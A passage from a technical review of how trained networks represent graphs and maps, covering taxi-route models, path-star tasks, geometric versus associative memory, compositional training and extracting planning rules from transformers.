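| A–D | −0.57 | 0 |
| A–B | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| D–E | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| B–E | 0 | 0 |
| B–C | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| E–F | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| C–F | 0.57 | 0 |

The first coordinate runs from west to east and the second from south to north, although the calculation used only which streets meet.

In the second layer, some attention heads attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the target. Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called *Spectral Line Navigation*. It compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the target, finds the closest pair, and moves along that pair's edge at the current node. If a taxi at B is heading for F, the streets B–C and B–E both come within 0.57 of a street at F, while A–B comes no closer than 1.00. The taxi therefore goes to either C or E, both of which are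 correct next steps.

The algorithm found shortest paths in 99.32% of the test cases, almost the same rate as the network. This match is less impressive than it looks because the algorithm may have had several attempts at some graphs where the network had one. One coordinate was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and Cohen and colleagues used more for the others, apparently adding coordinates until the path was right. They also did not edit the edge vectors to see whether the network's path would change.

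Other evidence for a distance method is less direct. The network first learned to connect nodes that share an edge, then improved on all longer paths at once. A search that grows one step at a time would presumably learn short paths before long ones. The network's errors were concentrated in graphs that had other paths only slightly longer than the best one, where a small error in distance is most likely to lead to the wrong path.

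Cohen and colleagues also predicted that the vectors would need at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges, which is up to 45 for ten nodes. Networks with 64 or more dimensions learned the task, and a network with 32 failed until the researchers limited the graphs to 25 edges. This fits the spectral account, but any method that stores each edge separately would need a similar number of dimensions.

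### Writing the search out

A distance method commits to each step without trying alternatives, but a model can also write out a search before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that two layers are enough for depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back to try another. Two layers are also enough for Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. For graphs listed in the prompt, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) extends the theory from what transformers can represent to what they can learn through training. In practice, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that models learned written-out depth-first search more easily than search without written steps, but still struggled on larger graphs.

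The most efficient kind of search is not the easiest to learn. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) gave every edge in graphs of up to seven layers a numerical weight, and trained a three-layer transformer to find the path with the lowest total weight. Without written steps, the transformer failed on the larger graphs even after about 340,000 examples.

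They then compared several kinds of written search. An efficient search, which works through the graph layer by layer and records the shortest path to each node, took 33 steps on average. A depth-first search, which often has to revise earlier results when it finds a shorter path to a node, took 58. When both networks were trained on 128 million tokens, the one trained on depth-first searches was more accurate on new graphs, although it had seen about a third fewer examples. Its lead was even larger when both were trained on the same number of graphs.

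Accuracy was higher when the network predicted the next token more confidently. Its confidence was highest for depth-first search, where each step usually extends the path just written. Length alone does not explain the differences in accuracy. When Alberghi and colleagues wrote every step of the efficient search twice, accuracy fell slightly, and searches in random order, which took 43 steps, gave the worst results of the three basic kinds.

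However, the experiment's design may have exaggerated the difference. When several partial paths of the same length were available, the program that wrote the training examples chose among them at random. This happens constantly in a layer-by-layer search, so its next step is often impossible to predict. A model trained on an efficient search with a fixed order might do much better. That would mean predictable searches are easier to learn, whether or not they are efficient.

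### Could the taxi model find shortest paths without a good map?

The taxi models output only turns, so they can't do any of this written work. Yet Vafa and colleagues' model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of unseen trips, even though Beckmann and colleagues could reliably locate only 12.7% of intersections in its activations. The model might combine the direction of the goal with stretches of road seen in training, which could explain both figures. No study has tested this, so what follows is inference.

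The compass alone can't be enough to find the shortest route. Even the random-walk model, which has a much better record of the streets, still took routes 1.26 times as long as the shortest ones after the edit that made it more direct. In a grid, many routes head the right way and differ only slightly in length, so a compass that is off by 25° will seldom pick out the shortest.

The model could get this precision from stretches of road it saw in training. Every section of a shortest path is also a shortest path, since a shorter section would shorten the whole. The training set has more than 600 routes per destination on average, and popular destinations have far more. So for most test trips to a busy destination, a longer training route to the same place probably passed through the origin or next to it. In *ALPINE*'s terms, these trips have degree 0 or 1, and the model hardly needs to join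 pieces of different training routes. The taxi model must also track its position, but shortest routes make that easier.

The high score suggests that the model rarely joins long segments. Two shortest paths placed end to end make a valid route but usually not the shortest one, so a model that relied on such joins would often reach the goal but take the shortest route much less often. If most test trips did require joins, the model would need fairly exact distances between places to score this high, which would be much closer to having a map.

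Sorting the test trips by degree would help decide between these explanations. If the model relies on familiar stretches, its accuracy should drop sharply at degree 2, as it did in the *ALPINE* experiments. If it has learned good estimates of distance, its accuracy should stay near 97%. The compass needs a separate test, because Beckmann and colleagues steered the shortest-path model with its compass but removed the compass only from the random-walk model. Nobody knows how many of the shortest paths depend on the compass.

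## Does memorising single steps produce more than a table of steps?

A model that could estimate distances well would be much closer to having a map than one that had only memorised roads, and it may not need long routes to learn those distances. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to memorise the edges of a graph one at a time, each as a pair of neighbouring nodes, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. The networks' vectors for the nodes came to reflect distances of many steps, although no training example was longer than one step.

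### Two ways to store the same streets

Take the five places on which the simplified *ALPINE* model failed, laid out in a row and joined by two-way streets:

```
T --- P --- Q --- R --- S
```

In an *associative memory*, each place u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W stores the streets. The score for going from u to v is

f(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all steps from a to b.

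Suppose T is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), P is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. W is then the adjacency matrix, which is a transition table, and the vectors contain no information about the streets. From P, the scores for T and Q are 1, and those for R and S are 0. To find that Q is the right step from P towards S, the network has to look up the place before S, which is R, and then the place before R, which is Q.

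A *geometric memory* has no matrix in its simplest form. The score is the inner product of the two vectors:

f(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

The vectors therefore have to reflect the layout of the streets. Eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian can supply them, as they did for the streets of the six-junction town. This time we use the ordinary Laplacian, which has the number of streets at each place on its diagonal and −1 for each pair of neighbours. Its eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is constant and tells us nothing. The next two give these coordinates:

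| Place | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Inner product with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.30 |
| P | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Q | 0.00 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| R | −0.37 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| S | −0.60 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The last column uses half of the second coordinate, to imitate trained vectors in which the smoothest pattern dominates. The score rises steadily towards S, so a taxi at P can choose its next step by comparing its two neighbours, without a chain of lookups. Q scores −0.08 and T scores −0.30, so the taxi goes to Q.

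If the second coordinate had full weight, T would score −0.10 and seem closer to S than P or Q, because the two coordinates together bend the street into a horseshoe. Geometric memory is less exact than a table. From P, Q scores 0.03 and R scores −0.13, a much smaller gap than between the 1 and 0 in a table, and a place often scores highest with itself.

### The path-star task with the graph in the prompt

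In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task on which next-token training fails even though the solution is simple. In a *path-star graph*, several separate arms of equal length run outwards from a central node. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then names the centre and the outer end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to that end. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the end, because every node on an arm has only one node before it.

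Next-token training rewards a different method. When the model predicts a node, it sees the correct earlier nodes of the path, which is called *teacher forcing*. From the second node of an arm onwards, it can look up the previous node in the edge list and copy the node at the other end of its edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's involuntary cues.

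Only the choice of arm depends on the goal, and once the model has learned the cheat, the later nodes no longer help it learn that choice. To choose correctly, it has to learn a whole chain of lookups from the goal back to the centre. One wrong lookup makes the answer arbitrary, so a partly correct chain doesn't improve the model's predictions. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there are 100,000 possible chains. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under some assumptions, training can do no better than search through them, so training time grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

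The researchers trained transformers and Mamba models (which use a running state instead of attention) on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing. When given a randomly chosen first node, they nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the cheat.

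Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. Models that wrote the path backwards learned the task, even when trained from scratch. When the researchers instead hid the correct earlier nodes during training, some models learned the task on the easier graphs, starting with the nodes nearest the goal. On most graphs, though, this second change made training so hard that the models couldn't fit even the training data.

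Transformers have learned to solve mazes and find shortest paths in small graphs, so they do not fail on every graph given in a prompt. Those tasks were probably easier to start learning because their paths varied in length, which let a model learn from short paths before long ones. The arms of a path-star graph are all equally long, so a model has no shorter ones to learn from first.

### The same task with the graph in the weights

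Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on one fixed path-star graph and left it out of the prompt. The training data contained every edge in both directions, each as a separate two-token example. Other training examples gave the outer end of an arm and asked for the path to it from the centre. These path examples covered 75% of the arms. The networks were tested on the remaining arms, which they had seen only one edge at a time.

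On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, both transformers and Mamba models reached up to 100% accuracy on the unseen paths. Accuracy was lower on some graphs, but a random guess on a graph with 10,000 arms is right only 0.01% of the time.

In a stricter version, the researchers trained the networks only on the edges and the first node of each path. This removed most of what usually helps a network learn a chain of lookups, because there were no later nodes to learn from, no shorter paths to start with and no overlap between training and test arms. The networks still chose the correct arm with up to 100% accuracy. By *ALPINE*'s measure, a five-street trip learned only as single edges has degree 5, and Wang and colleagues mostly found much lower accuracy at degree 2 and above.

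Geometric memory can explain the success. If all the nodes on an arm have similar vectors, the network can compare the goal's vector with those of the centre's neighbours and choose the most similar. The trained vectors were arranged this way, including on the test arms. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the node vectors at their random starting values, the same transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

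The frozen network shows that the vectors have to change, but not exactly how the trained network uses them. A more direct test would be to move a goal's vector towards another arm and check whether the network then chooses that arm. One alternative, that the networks learned to work backwards from the goal, looks unlikely because they learned the nodes of the path in no particular order, when they should have learned the last ones first.

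The reversed edges were essential on the large graphs. A transformer trained only on edges pointing outwards did poorly at writing paths in either direction. One trained only on edges pointing inwards could write some paths from the end to the centre, which requires no choice, but not from the centre to the end. This resembles the *reversal curse*, in which a language model trained to recall B from A cannot recall A from B. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not know whether missing edges damage the layout or the network's ability to use it. On very small graphs, a layout formed even when the training edges ran in only one direction.

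A path-star graph is unusually well suited to geometric memory, because the network needs to store only which arm each goal is on. In a harder version, every node beyond the centre branched in two. Accuracy was still above chance, but the task was much harder when the training and test paths came from entirely separate branches.

Questions that can combine many kinds of step are harder still. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, study chains such as "the mother of the wife of x". With R relations and k steps, each person has Rᵏ possible chains, or 1,024 for two relations and ten steps. They show that a model that cannot write out intermediate answers in general needs either a very large lookup store or vectors big enough to hold the answers to all these chains. *ALPINE*-style path-finding lies between the two cases, because it has one kind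 of step but the right choice depends on both the current place and the goal. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also describes chains of facts held in a model's weights as difficult for standard transformers to learn.

Ravfogel and colleagues also show that organised vectors need not contain distances. In their networks, each person's vector combines codes for that person's facts, such as birthplace and occupation, and a small later layer picks out the one requested. When they froze this layer and supplied suitable vectors for new facts, it retrieved those facts without further training. A street network stored this way would still be a table, with P's vector holding the codes for T and Q. Evidence for a map therefore has to come from places several steps apart. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared the vectors of all pairs of nodes for this reason, and because the software that draws such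 layouts in three dimensions can itself add large-scale structure.

### Why not just store the table?

A network can't work out one edge of a graph from the others, so a table seems the natural way to memorise them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four reasons why a network might learn a layout instead.

Networks can learn to arrange the nodes without path-finding examples, since layouts also formed in networks trained only on edges. The pattern was much stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. When the researchers later trained an edge-only transformer to choose the first node of each path, it reached high accuracy on unseen arms. The accuracy soon collapsed with further training, but the network must already have had a useful layout when the path-finding examples began.

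A lack of room for a table doesn't explain the layout either. An earlier theoretical result implies that a layer of width 400 can store roughly 160,000 associations, more than the 100,000 or so needed for a graph with 50,000 nodes, counting both directions. The researchers also trained small networks with the node vectors frozen and only one matrix trainable, which forces the network to use a table, and it memorised all the edges. When the vectors were free to change, the same design formed a layout, even without the usual penalties on large weights.

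Speed does not explain in general why networks learn a layout instead of a table, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, sometimes finds the table sooner. In networks with 512-dimensional vectors, a table formed in two updates, while a layout took a hundred or more. This comparison favours the table, because the researchers froze the vectors and used a higher learning rate when training the table. When they reduced the vectors to 32 dimensions, the table took about 500 updates on two of the graphs, so the results do not show that tables are always quicker to learn.

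Finally, a layout might be shorter to describe than a table. A table needs about |E| log₂|V| bits for |E| edges and |V| nodes, since each entry stores one neighbour. A layout needs |V| m log₂ Δ bits if each node has m coordinates with Δ possible values. For a ring of 15 nodes, the table takes about 59 bits and a two-dimensional layout about 87. Storing both directions doubles the table to 117 bits, which makes the layout slightly shorter. That small saving cannot be the whole reason layouts form, because they also formed on small graphs when the training data contained only one direction.

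These experiments reject simple versions of the four explanations, but the layout does not always appear. On a ring, the researchers obtained a pure table by starting with much longer random vectors, using a low learning rate and applying no penalties. A higher learning rate, or a penalty on large weights, restored some of the layout. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular and already work well as labels for a table, so small updates probably leave them mostly unchanged. Whether a model learns a table or a layout therefore depends partly on the details of optimisation, even if speed alone does not decide it.

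### How training can smooth the vectors

To find out where the layout comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler network in the style of *Node2Vec*, a method for assigning vectors to the nodes of a graph. It scores each possible next node by an inner product and has no matrix in between, so it cannot store an ordinary lookup table. Let V hold one node's vector in each row. Training on single edges changes V by

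ΔV = ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, A is the adjacency matrix, and D⁻¹ divides each row by the node's number of neighbours. P holds the network's current probabilities, so C measures the difference between the real neighbours and the predicted ones.

If the random starting vectors are long and nearly perpendicular, each node's best match is itself. P is then close to the identity matrix, and C is close to the negative of a Laplacian. Each update multiplies the component along a Laplacian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ. For the five-place street, the ordinary Laplacian is a reasonable approximation, with non-zero eigenvalues 0.38, 1.38, 2.62 and 3.62. With η = 0.1 and C held fixed, the four corresponding patterns shrink to 68%, 23%, 5% and 1% of their original size after ten updates. The one that shrinks least changes slowly from T to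 S.

In reality, C also changes. As neighbouring vectors become more alike, the network assigns less probability to staying at the current node, and the eigenvalues of C rise towards zero. The eigenvalues for the smooth patterns reach zero first, so those patterns stop shrinking while the others keep shrinking. This tendency to keep smooth patterns is a *spectral bias*, and it explains how a network trained on single edges can encode information about the whole graph.

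Earlier theories usually attributed such a bias to vectors with too few dimensions, penalties on large weights, early stopping or training on longer paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used 100-dimensional vectors for graphs with far fewer than 100 nodes and trained only on single edges, without penalties, but the network still used only two dimensions for a ring or a grid. Their mathematical account is incomplete because it assumes that P and V keep the same eigenvectors throughout training, which they observed but could not prove. A pattern that gives every node the same value can also eventually dominate, so training may have to stop before then.

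The account explains which layout forms when a network cannot store a table, but it leaves open the main question about transformers, which is why they so often form a layout even though they can store a table. The transformers' layouts were less regular than the simpler network's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of memory, but have no method for separating them in a network with many layers.

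Deeper networks can also learn patterns that alternate along a street, putting neighbours far apart and places two steps from each other close together. These patterns help by lowering a node's score with itself, which would otherwise be too high. A network may therefore have stored the graph in its vectors even if the similarities between those vectors don't look like distances.

A related bias appears when a model forms representations from a graph in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proves this for a simplified setting. The rough layout of Manhattan in the random-walk taxi model might come from something like spectral bias, since each step of a random walk is local. But the analysis does not cover that case directly, because it starts from a token for each place, which the taxi model lacks.

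### Why the *ALPINE* networks did not join their routes

On the path-star task, Wang and colleagues' simplified model would do no better than guessing. No path-finding example in training has the end of a test arm as its goal, so the model's weights for those goals would stay at their starting values. Real transformers reached up to 100% accuracy, so the limit proved for the simplified model does not apply to transformers in general.

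The theorem and the path-star result can both be right because they treat node vectors differently. The proof gives every node its own fixed dimension, so the model cannot represent two nodes as similar. In effect, the proof assumes an associative memory. But Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with learned vectors, and most of those failed to join routes too.

| | Wang and colleagues, proof | Wang and colleagues, transformers | Noroozizadeh and colleagues, large graphs |
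|---|---|---|---|
| Node vectors | Fixed, one dimension per node | Learned, 120 dimensions | Learned, 384 or 784 dimensions |
| Layers | 1, attention fixed on the goal | 1 to 6 | 12 |
| Graph | One-way | One-way, 100 to 500 nodes | Separate arms, up to 50,000 nodes |
| Training examples | Routes with a named goal | Routes with a named goal | Single edges in both directions, and routes for 75% of arms |
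| Connections absent from training routes | Not learned | Mostly not learned | Learned, with up to 100% accuracy |

Depth is an unlikely explanation, because small single-layer transformers also formed layouts. Size is hardly more convincing, since the *ALPINE* graphs were far smaller, and the vectors for the 100-node graph had more than 100 dimensions.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their networks memorised single edges, while those of Wang and colleagues learned from paths. The *ALPINE* evidence only partly fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained their simplified model on every one-step path in a ten-node graph, and it still did not infer any longer connections. But that model cannot form a layout from any data, so the experiment does not show how training on edges would affect an ordinary transformer. The data formats also differ, since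 a one-step path in *ALPINE* gives the goal before the step, while the path-star edges are just pairs of neighbours.

The direction of the edges seems more important to me. The *ALPINE* networks never saw a step in reverse, because their graphs had only one-way edges. In a control experiment on the large path-star graphs, transformers trained without reversed edges also failed to find paths from the centre.

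One-way edges also make closeness a worse guide. In the example of the five places, one-way streets run from P to Q, Q to R, R to S and P to T. Suppose another runs from S to T. A taxi at P bound for S should still go to Q, because T is a dead end. But T is joined directly to S, while Q is two streets away from it. An inner product is the same in both directions, so a simple geometric memory built from these streets would tend to send the taxi to T. A deeper network could correct for direction, but it would have to learn more than closeness. The problem never arises in a path-star graph, because the neighbour closest to the goal is always on the arm that leads to the goal.

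One-way graphs are therefore the most plausible reason the experiments disagree, though the missing edge examples may also contribute. The results of Khona and colleagues count against a stronger claim, because their transformers apparently joined pieces of different routes on one-way graphs. Training the *ALPINE* transformers on the same graphs with two-way streets, with and without separate edge examples, would show how much each difference matters.

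## Can a model infer steps and tasks that its routes never showed?

On the large path-star graphs, networks found unseen paths from the centre only if their training data contained every edge in both directions. A person with a street plan could work out the reversed edges, because if going east from A leads to B on a two-way street, going west from B leads back to A. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested whether networks can learn such rules from routes and use them to fill gaps.

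### Worlds with a rule and some missing steps

Most of their worlds have 1,024 places and a few actions. Each action leads from any given place to exactly one place. The steps are random, except that they obey one rule:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Inverse | West undoes East |
| Commutative | East then South leads to the same place as South then East |
| Composition | Action C always does the same as A followed by B |
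| Periodic | Repeating an action three times leads back to the start |
| Copy | Two actions always lead to the same place |

The researchers trained networks on 95% of the steps and withheld the other 5%, all of which follow from the training steps. A step follows if every world that obeys the rule and contains the training steps also contains that step. The training data do not include the rule itself, so a network has to discover it as well as apply it.

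They compared two kinds of training on the same paths, which name both places and actions. For the path from A to B to E in the six-junction town (A, B and C above D, E and F), a network in *next-state training* receives "A, East" and has to predict B, then receives "A, East, B, South" and has to predict E. In *compositional training*, it has to make the same two predictions but receives only "A, East, South" for the second.

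With next-state training, the networks learned all the training steps but did no better than chance on the withheld ones, except in the copy worlds. Making a transformer 17 times larger, the world eight times larger or the training twice as long did not help. With compositional training on two-step paths, the networks got 96% of the withheld steps right on average in the inverse, commutative and composition worlds, though they still failed in the periodic ones. The pattern was the same for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (the family that includes Mamba), so success here depended on the training and very little on the architecture.

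Next-state training may fail because the network can do the training task with only a transition table. When the input includes B, the network can predict E by looking up "B, South", so it doesn't need to store how South relates to any other action. When B is missing, the network has to compute a result for "A, East" internally and then apply South to it. It could do this by representing East as the same kind of change at every place, and West as the opposite change. What the network learned about West elsewhere would then also apply at B. Detkov and Thomson tested only the networks' answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

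The wrong answers also suggest that the networks learned a table. If the step west from B to A is missing from the training data, a network trained on next states will often answer C, where the step east from B leads. Across the four harder rules, 64% of the errors after next-state training were copies of another action's result, compared with 36% after compositional training. The networks behaved as if two actions were identical, although the actions had different results almost everywhere in the training data. They had probably learned which places follow B, but had not learned well enough which action leads to each one.

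The foraging model of Baumgartner and colleagues learned to close loops even though it saw the name of every place along its walks. It met a new grid in every prompt, and its training walks often returned to a place by a new step, so training penalised it for failing to infer such steps. In a fixed world, by contrast, a network can get a perfect training score without inferring anything.

The taxi models fall between the two kinds of training. Turn tokens hide the intermediate intersections, as compositional training does. But the models predict turns, so training never directly corrects their mistakes about where a turn leads. Manhattan also has many one-way streets, where the inverse rule would add streets that don't exist.

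### How much evidence a rule needs

Compositional training takes many updates and many examples to produce these inferences. In the inverse world, a transformer had learned every training step after 1,200 updates but needed 16,000 to get half of the withheld steps right. In the composition world, accuracy was 93% when 922 training steps illustrated the rule, 24% with 256 and 2% with 31.

Part of the success in the composition world comes from a shortcut. When step C from some place is withheld, the training paths may still include A followed by B from that place, which leads to the same destination. When Detkov and Thomson removed those paths, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, which is still far above chance, so the shortcut isn't essential.

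The failure on periodic rules is harder to explain. The researchers tried cycles of three, four and five steps, with training paths of up to eight steps, long enough to complete a cycle, but accuracy stayed at chance. A regular street grid doesn't need a separate periodic rule, because the inverse and commutative rules are enough to ensure that driving north, east, south and west around a block leads back to the start.

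### Inferences that depend on other inferences

Some missing steps follow directly from the training data, while others follow only once another missing step is known. Detkov and Thomson define a step's *proof depth* as the fewest rounds of inference needed to reach it.

Suppose the town has a third row of junctions, G, H and I, at the bottom, and the steps east from D and from G are both missing from the data. In the data, East then South leads from A to E, and South leads from A to D. By the commutative rule, East must lead from D to E, so this step has depth 1. The same argument one row lower shows that East leads from G to H, but it uses the inferred step from D to E, so the step from G has depth 2.

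In a commutative world with missing steps of depths 1 to 8, a transformer trained on two-step paths got 95% of the missing steps right at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4, and was at chance at greater depths. Longer training paths raised accuracy at depth 2 to about 92% with three hidden-state steps per path and to 95% with four, although accuracy levelled off at roughly 20% for the deepest steps.

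With four-step paths, the transformer also learned the steps in order of depth. It reached half its final accuracy after 26,000 updates at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2, 102,000 at depth 3 and 236,000 at depth 4. Only 3% of its correct answers came before it got the prerequisite steps right, against 11% in a comparison that shuffled steps of the same depth. The general order of learning by depth therefore does not fully explain the low percentage. The network seems to learn new steps outwards from the known ones, one inference at a time.

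Someone with a good map, with accurate coordinates for every place, could complete a missing district as easily as a missing street, since the coordinates would give all the steps at once. The sharp fall with depth therefore suggests that these networks had learned a local rule and applied it imperfectly, rather than a layout of the whole world.

### A simulated house and invented families

Detkov and Thomson repeated the comparison in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, where an agent can move left, right, forward or backward. The inverse and commutative rules hold only about 80% of the time there, because the agent sometimes bumps into things. The researchers withheld steps away from obstacles, where the rules do hold. They trained some transformers to predict the next view and others to predict only a label for the next place. Since neighbouring views look alike, they also measured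 how often simply shifting the pixels of the current view would identify the next one:

| What the network predicts | Rule | Pixel shift | Intermediate steps shown | Intermediate steps hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next view | Inverse | 41% | 50% | 83% |
| Next view | Commutative | 44% | 51% | 93% |
| Next place | Inverse | – | Chance | 94% |
| Next place | Commutative | – | Chance | 98% |

In the last two rows, where visual similarity could not help, next-state training again produced no inference, so its scores of around 50% on the views probably came from similarities between the pictures rather than from learning how the moves relate.

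The researchers then fine-tuned language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people from Wikidata, a public database. One version of the training text named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included single facts. With the first wording, the models got about 1% of the withheld facts right. With the second, they got 45% right for inverse relations (predecessor and successor) and 73% for grandparents. The grandparent score is less impressive than it looks, because a model trained on "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" only has to learn that "grandparent" means "parent's parent".

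Neither wording taught the models to get from "parent" to "child". A parent may have several children, so the relation has no single inverse. In artificial family trees, a transformer with compositional training got 99% of the withheld steps right when every parent had one child. A 10% chance of a second child cut this to 63%, and a 75% chance to 3% or less. The method depends heavily on each action having exactly one result, which is true of turns in a city but not of many relations in language.

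### Learning a new task from a few examples

A map should also help with tasks unrelated to predicting routes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and called it an *inductive-bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. They train the whole network on a small new task and examine how it generalises, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

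For the six-junction town, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Give each junction a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on a few routes, each with the label of the junction where it ends.
3. Record the labels that the network predicts for other routes.
4. Repeat with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.

If the network generalises by junction, two routes that end at E should get the same label in every repetition, even when no labelled route ended there. A route that ends at B and one that ends at E should get the same label only about half the time. Vafa and colleagues score the first requirement as *respecting state* and the second as *distinguishing state*, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They used 100 random tasks with 100 examples each.

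On a line of five positions, where the moves are left, right and stay, a transformer's top prediction was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, which is a recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the architecture matters here. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict 20 million games did not help the transformer use the board in new tasks.

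But the earlier training helped a great deal when Vafa and colleagues tried actual tasks about the board. The trained transformer correctly judged which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. The random labels may partly explain the discrepancy. With random labels, the labels of two boards that differ by one disc are completely unrelated, whereas a network that represents individual squares will tend to give them the same label. The distinction score counts this as a failure, although it is a sensible way to generalise. A map with distances would have the same problem, because neighbouring junctions would get similar labels. The score for respecting state avoids this objection, since two routes to the same place should get the same label on any map. The low score on the line is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than the distinction score on Othello.

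### Planets without gravity

The same study applied the probe to planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. When the researchers fitted a formula to its predicted forces for each of five samples of simulated solar systems, they got five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law. A simple method that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task was feasible.

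*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the tokens. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and tokens for neighbouring positions started with unrelated vectors. After training, the best linear readout of the coordinates from these vectors still had an R² of only about 0.86. The network therefore had to calculate distances and forces from an imprecise representation of position.

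Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the past positions so that small errors would not accumulate. With 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the probes recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse. The network with the longer history made better long-range predictions.

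So a network can fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned a different regularity that predicts the data at least as well. The second result also depends heavily on the experiment's design. The researchers cut the history to two successive positions, which give the planet's location and velocity. That is everything needed to predict its next position in these simplified systems, so the researchers had selected the relevant state for the network. They also used ordinary probes, so we don't know whether the new networks would learn to predict forces from a few examples.

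### When places share the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that their board and line models group together states with the same legal next moves instead of using the full state. On the five-position line, the three middle positions allow the same moves. The transformer's distinction score there was 0.63 for pairs that share their legal moves and 0.71 for other pairs. The gap was wider on Othello, where the scores were 0.46 and 0.63. All five architectures scored lower on pairs that share their legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

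The grouping doesn't rule out a faithful map, however. Beckmann and colleagues reply that it coexists with one in the random-walk taxi model.

The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. An inductive-bias probe shows which differences stand out enough to guide learning from 100 examples, while Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the differences are present and affect the next move. If someone fine-tuned the taxi model to predict parking prices from a few intersections, it might give similar prices to distant intersections with the same exits, even though it can tell them apart when predicting the next move. Neither team has run the inductive-bias probe on the taxi model to check this.

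### Rules that a planner can use

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) reports a more favourable result, in a setting where researchers can extract a network's rules and use them directly. The paper uses STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems that describes a situation as a set of true facts, and an action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. For example, driving from A to B requires "taxi at A", deletes that fact and adds "taxi at B".

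The networks learned from 100,000 sequences of actions, each action labelled as possible or impossible at that point. These labels give a network more information than ordinary routes do, because routes contain no illegal turns. Special actions at the start of each sequence set the initial facts, and others at the end tested which facts were true. The training therefore supplied the list of facts, but the networks had to learn how actions change them.

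To extract the rules, Núñez-Molina and colleagues used the trained network to predict, after every action, which of the test actions would now be possible. These predictions showed which facts were true at each moment. The researchers counted a fact as a requirement of an action if it was true at least 95% of the time just before that action, and they took the most common change in each fact as the action's effect on it. An ordinary planning program then used these rules to solve problems with new starting situations and goals.

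They compared several designs. The *STRIPS Transformer* has an attention head for each fact, and its weights directly encode requirements and effects. The *stick-breaking transformer* is much closer to a standard one, but its attention favours the most recent relevant action. Each relevant action takes a share of the attention, and earlier ones get only what remains. The standard transformer in the table uses rotary position encoding, a common way of marking the order of tokens:

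| Problem (larger version) | Standard: long sequences fully correct | Standard: problems solved with its rules | Stick-breaking: long sequences fully correct | Stick-breaking: problems solved with its rules | STRIPS Transformer: problems solved with its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 36% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 53% |
| Ferrying cars | 53% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 28% |
| Sliding tiles | 40% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 63% |
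| Maze | 58% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 0% |
| Delivering packages | 41% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |

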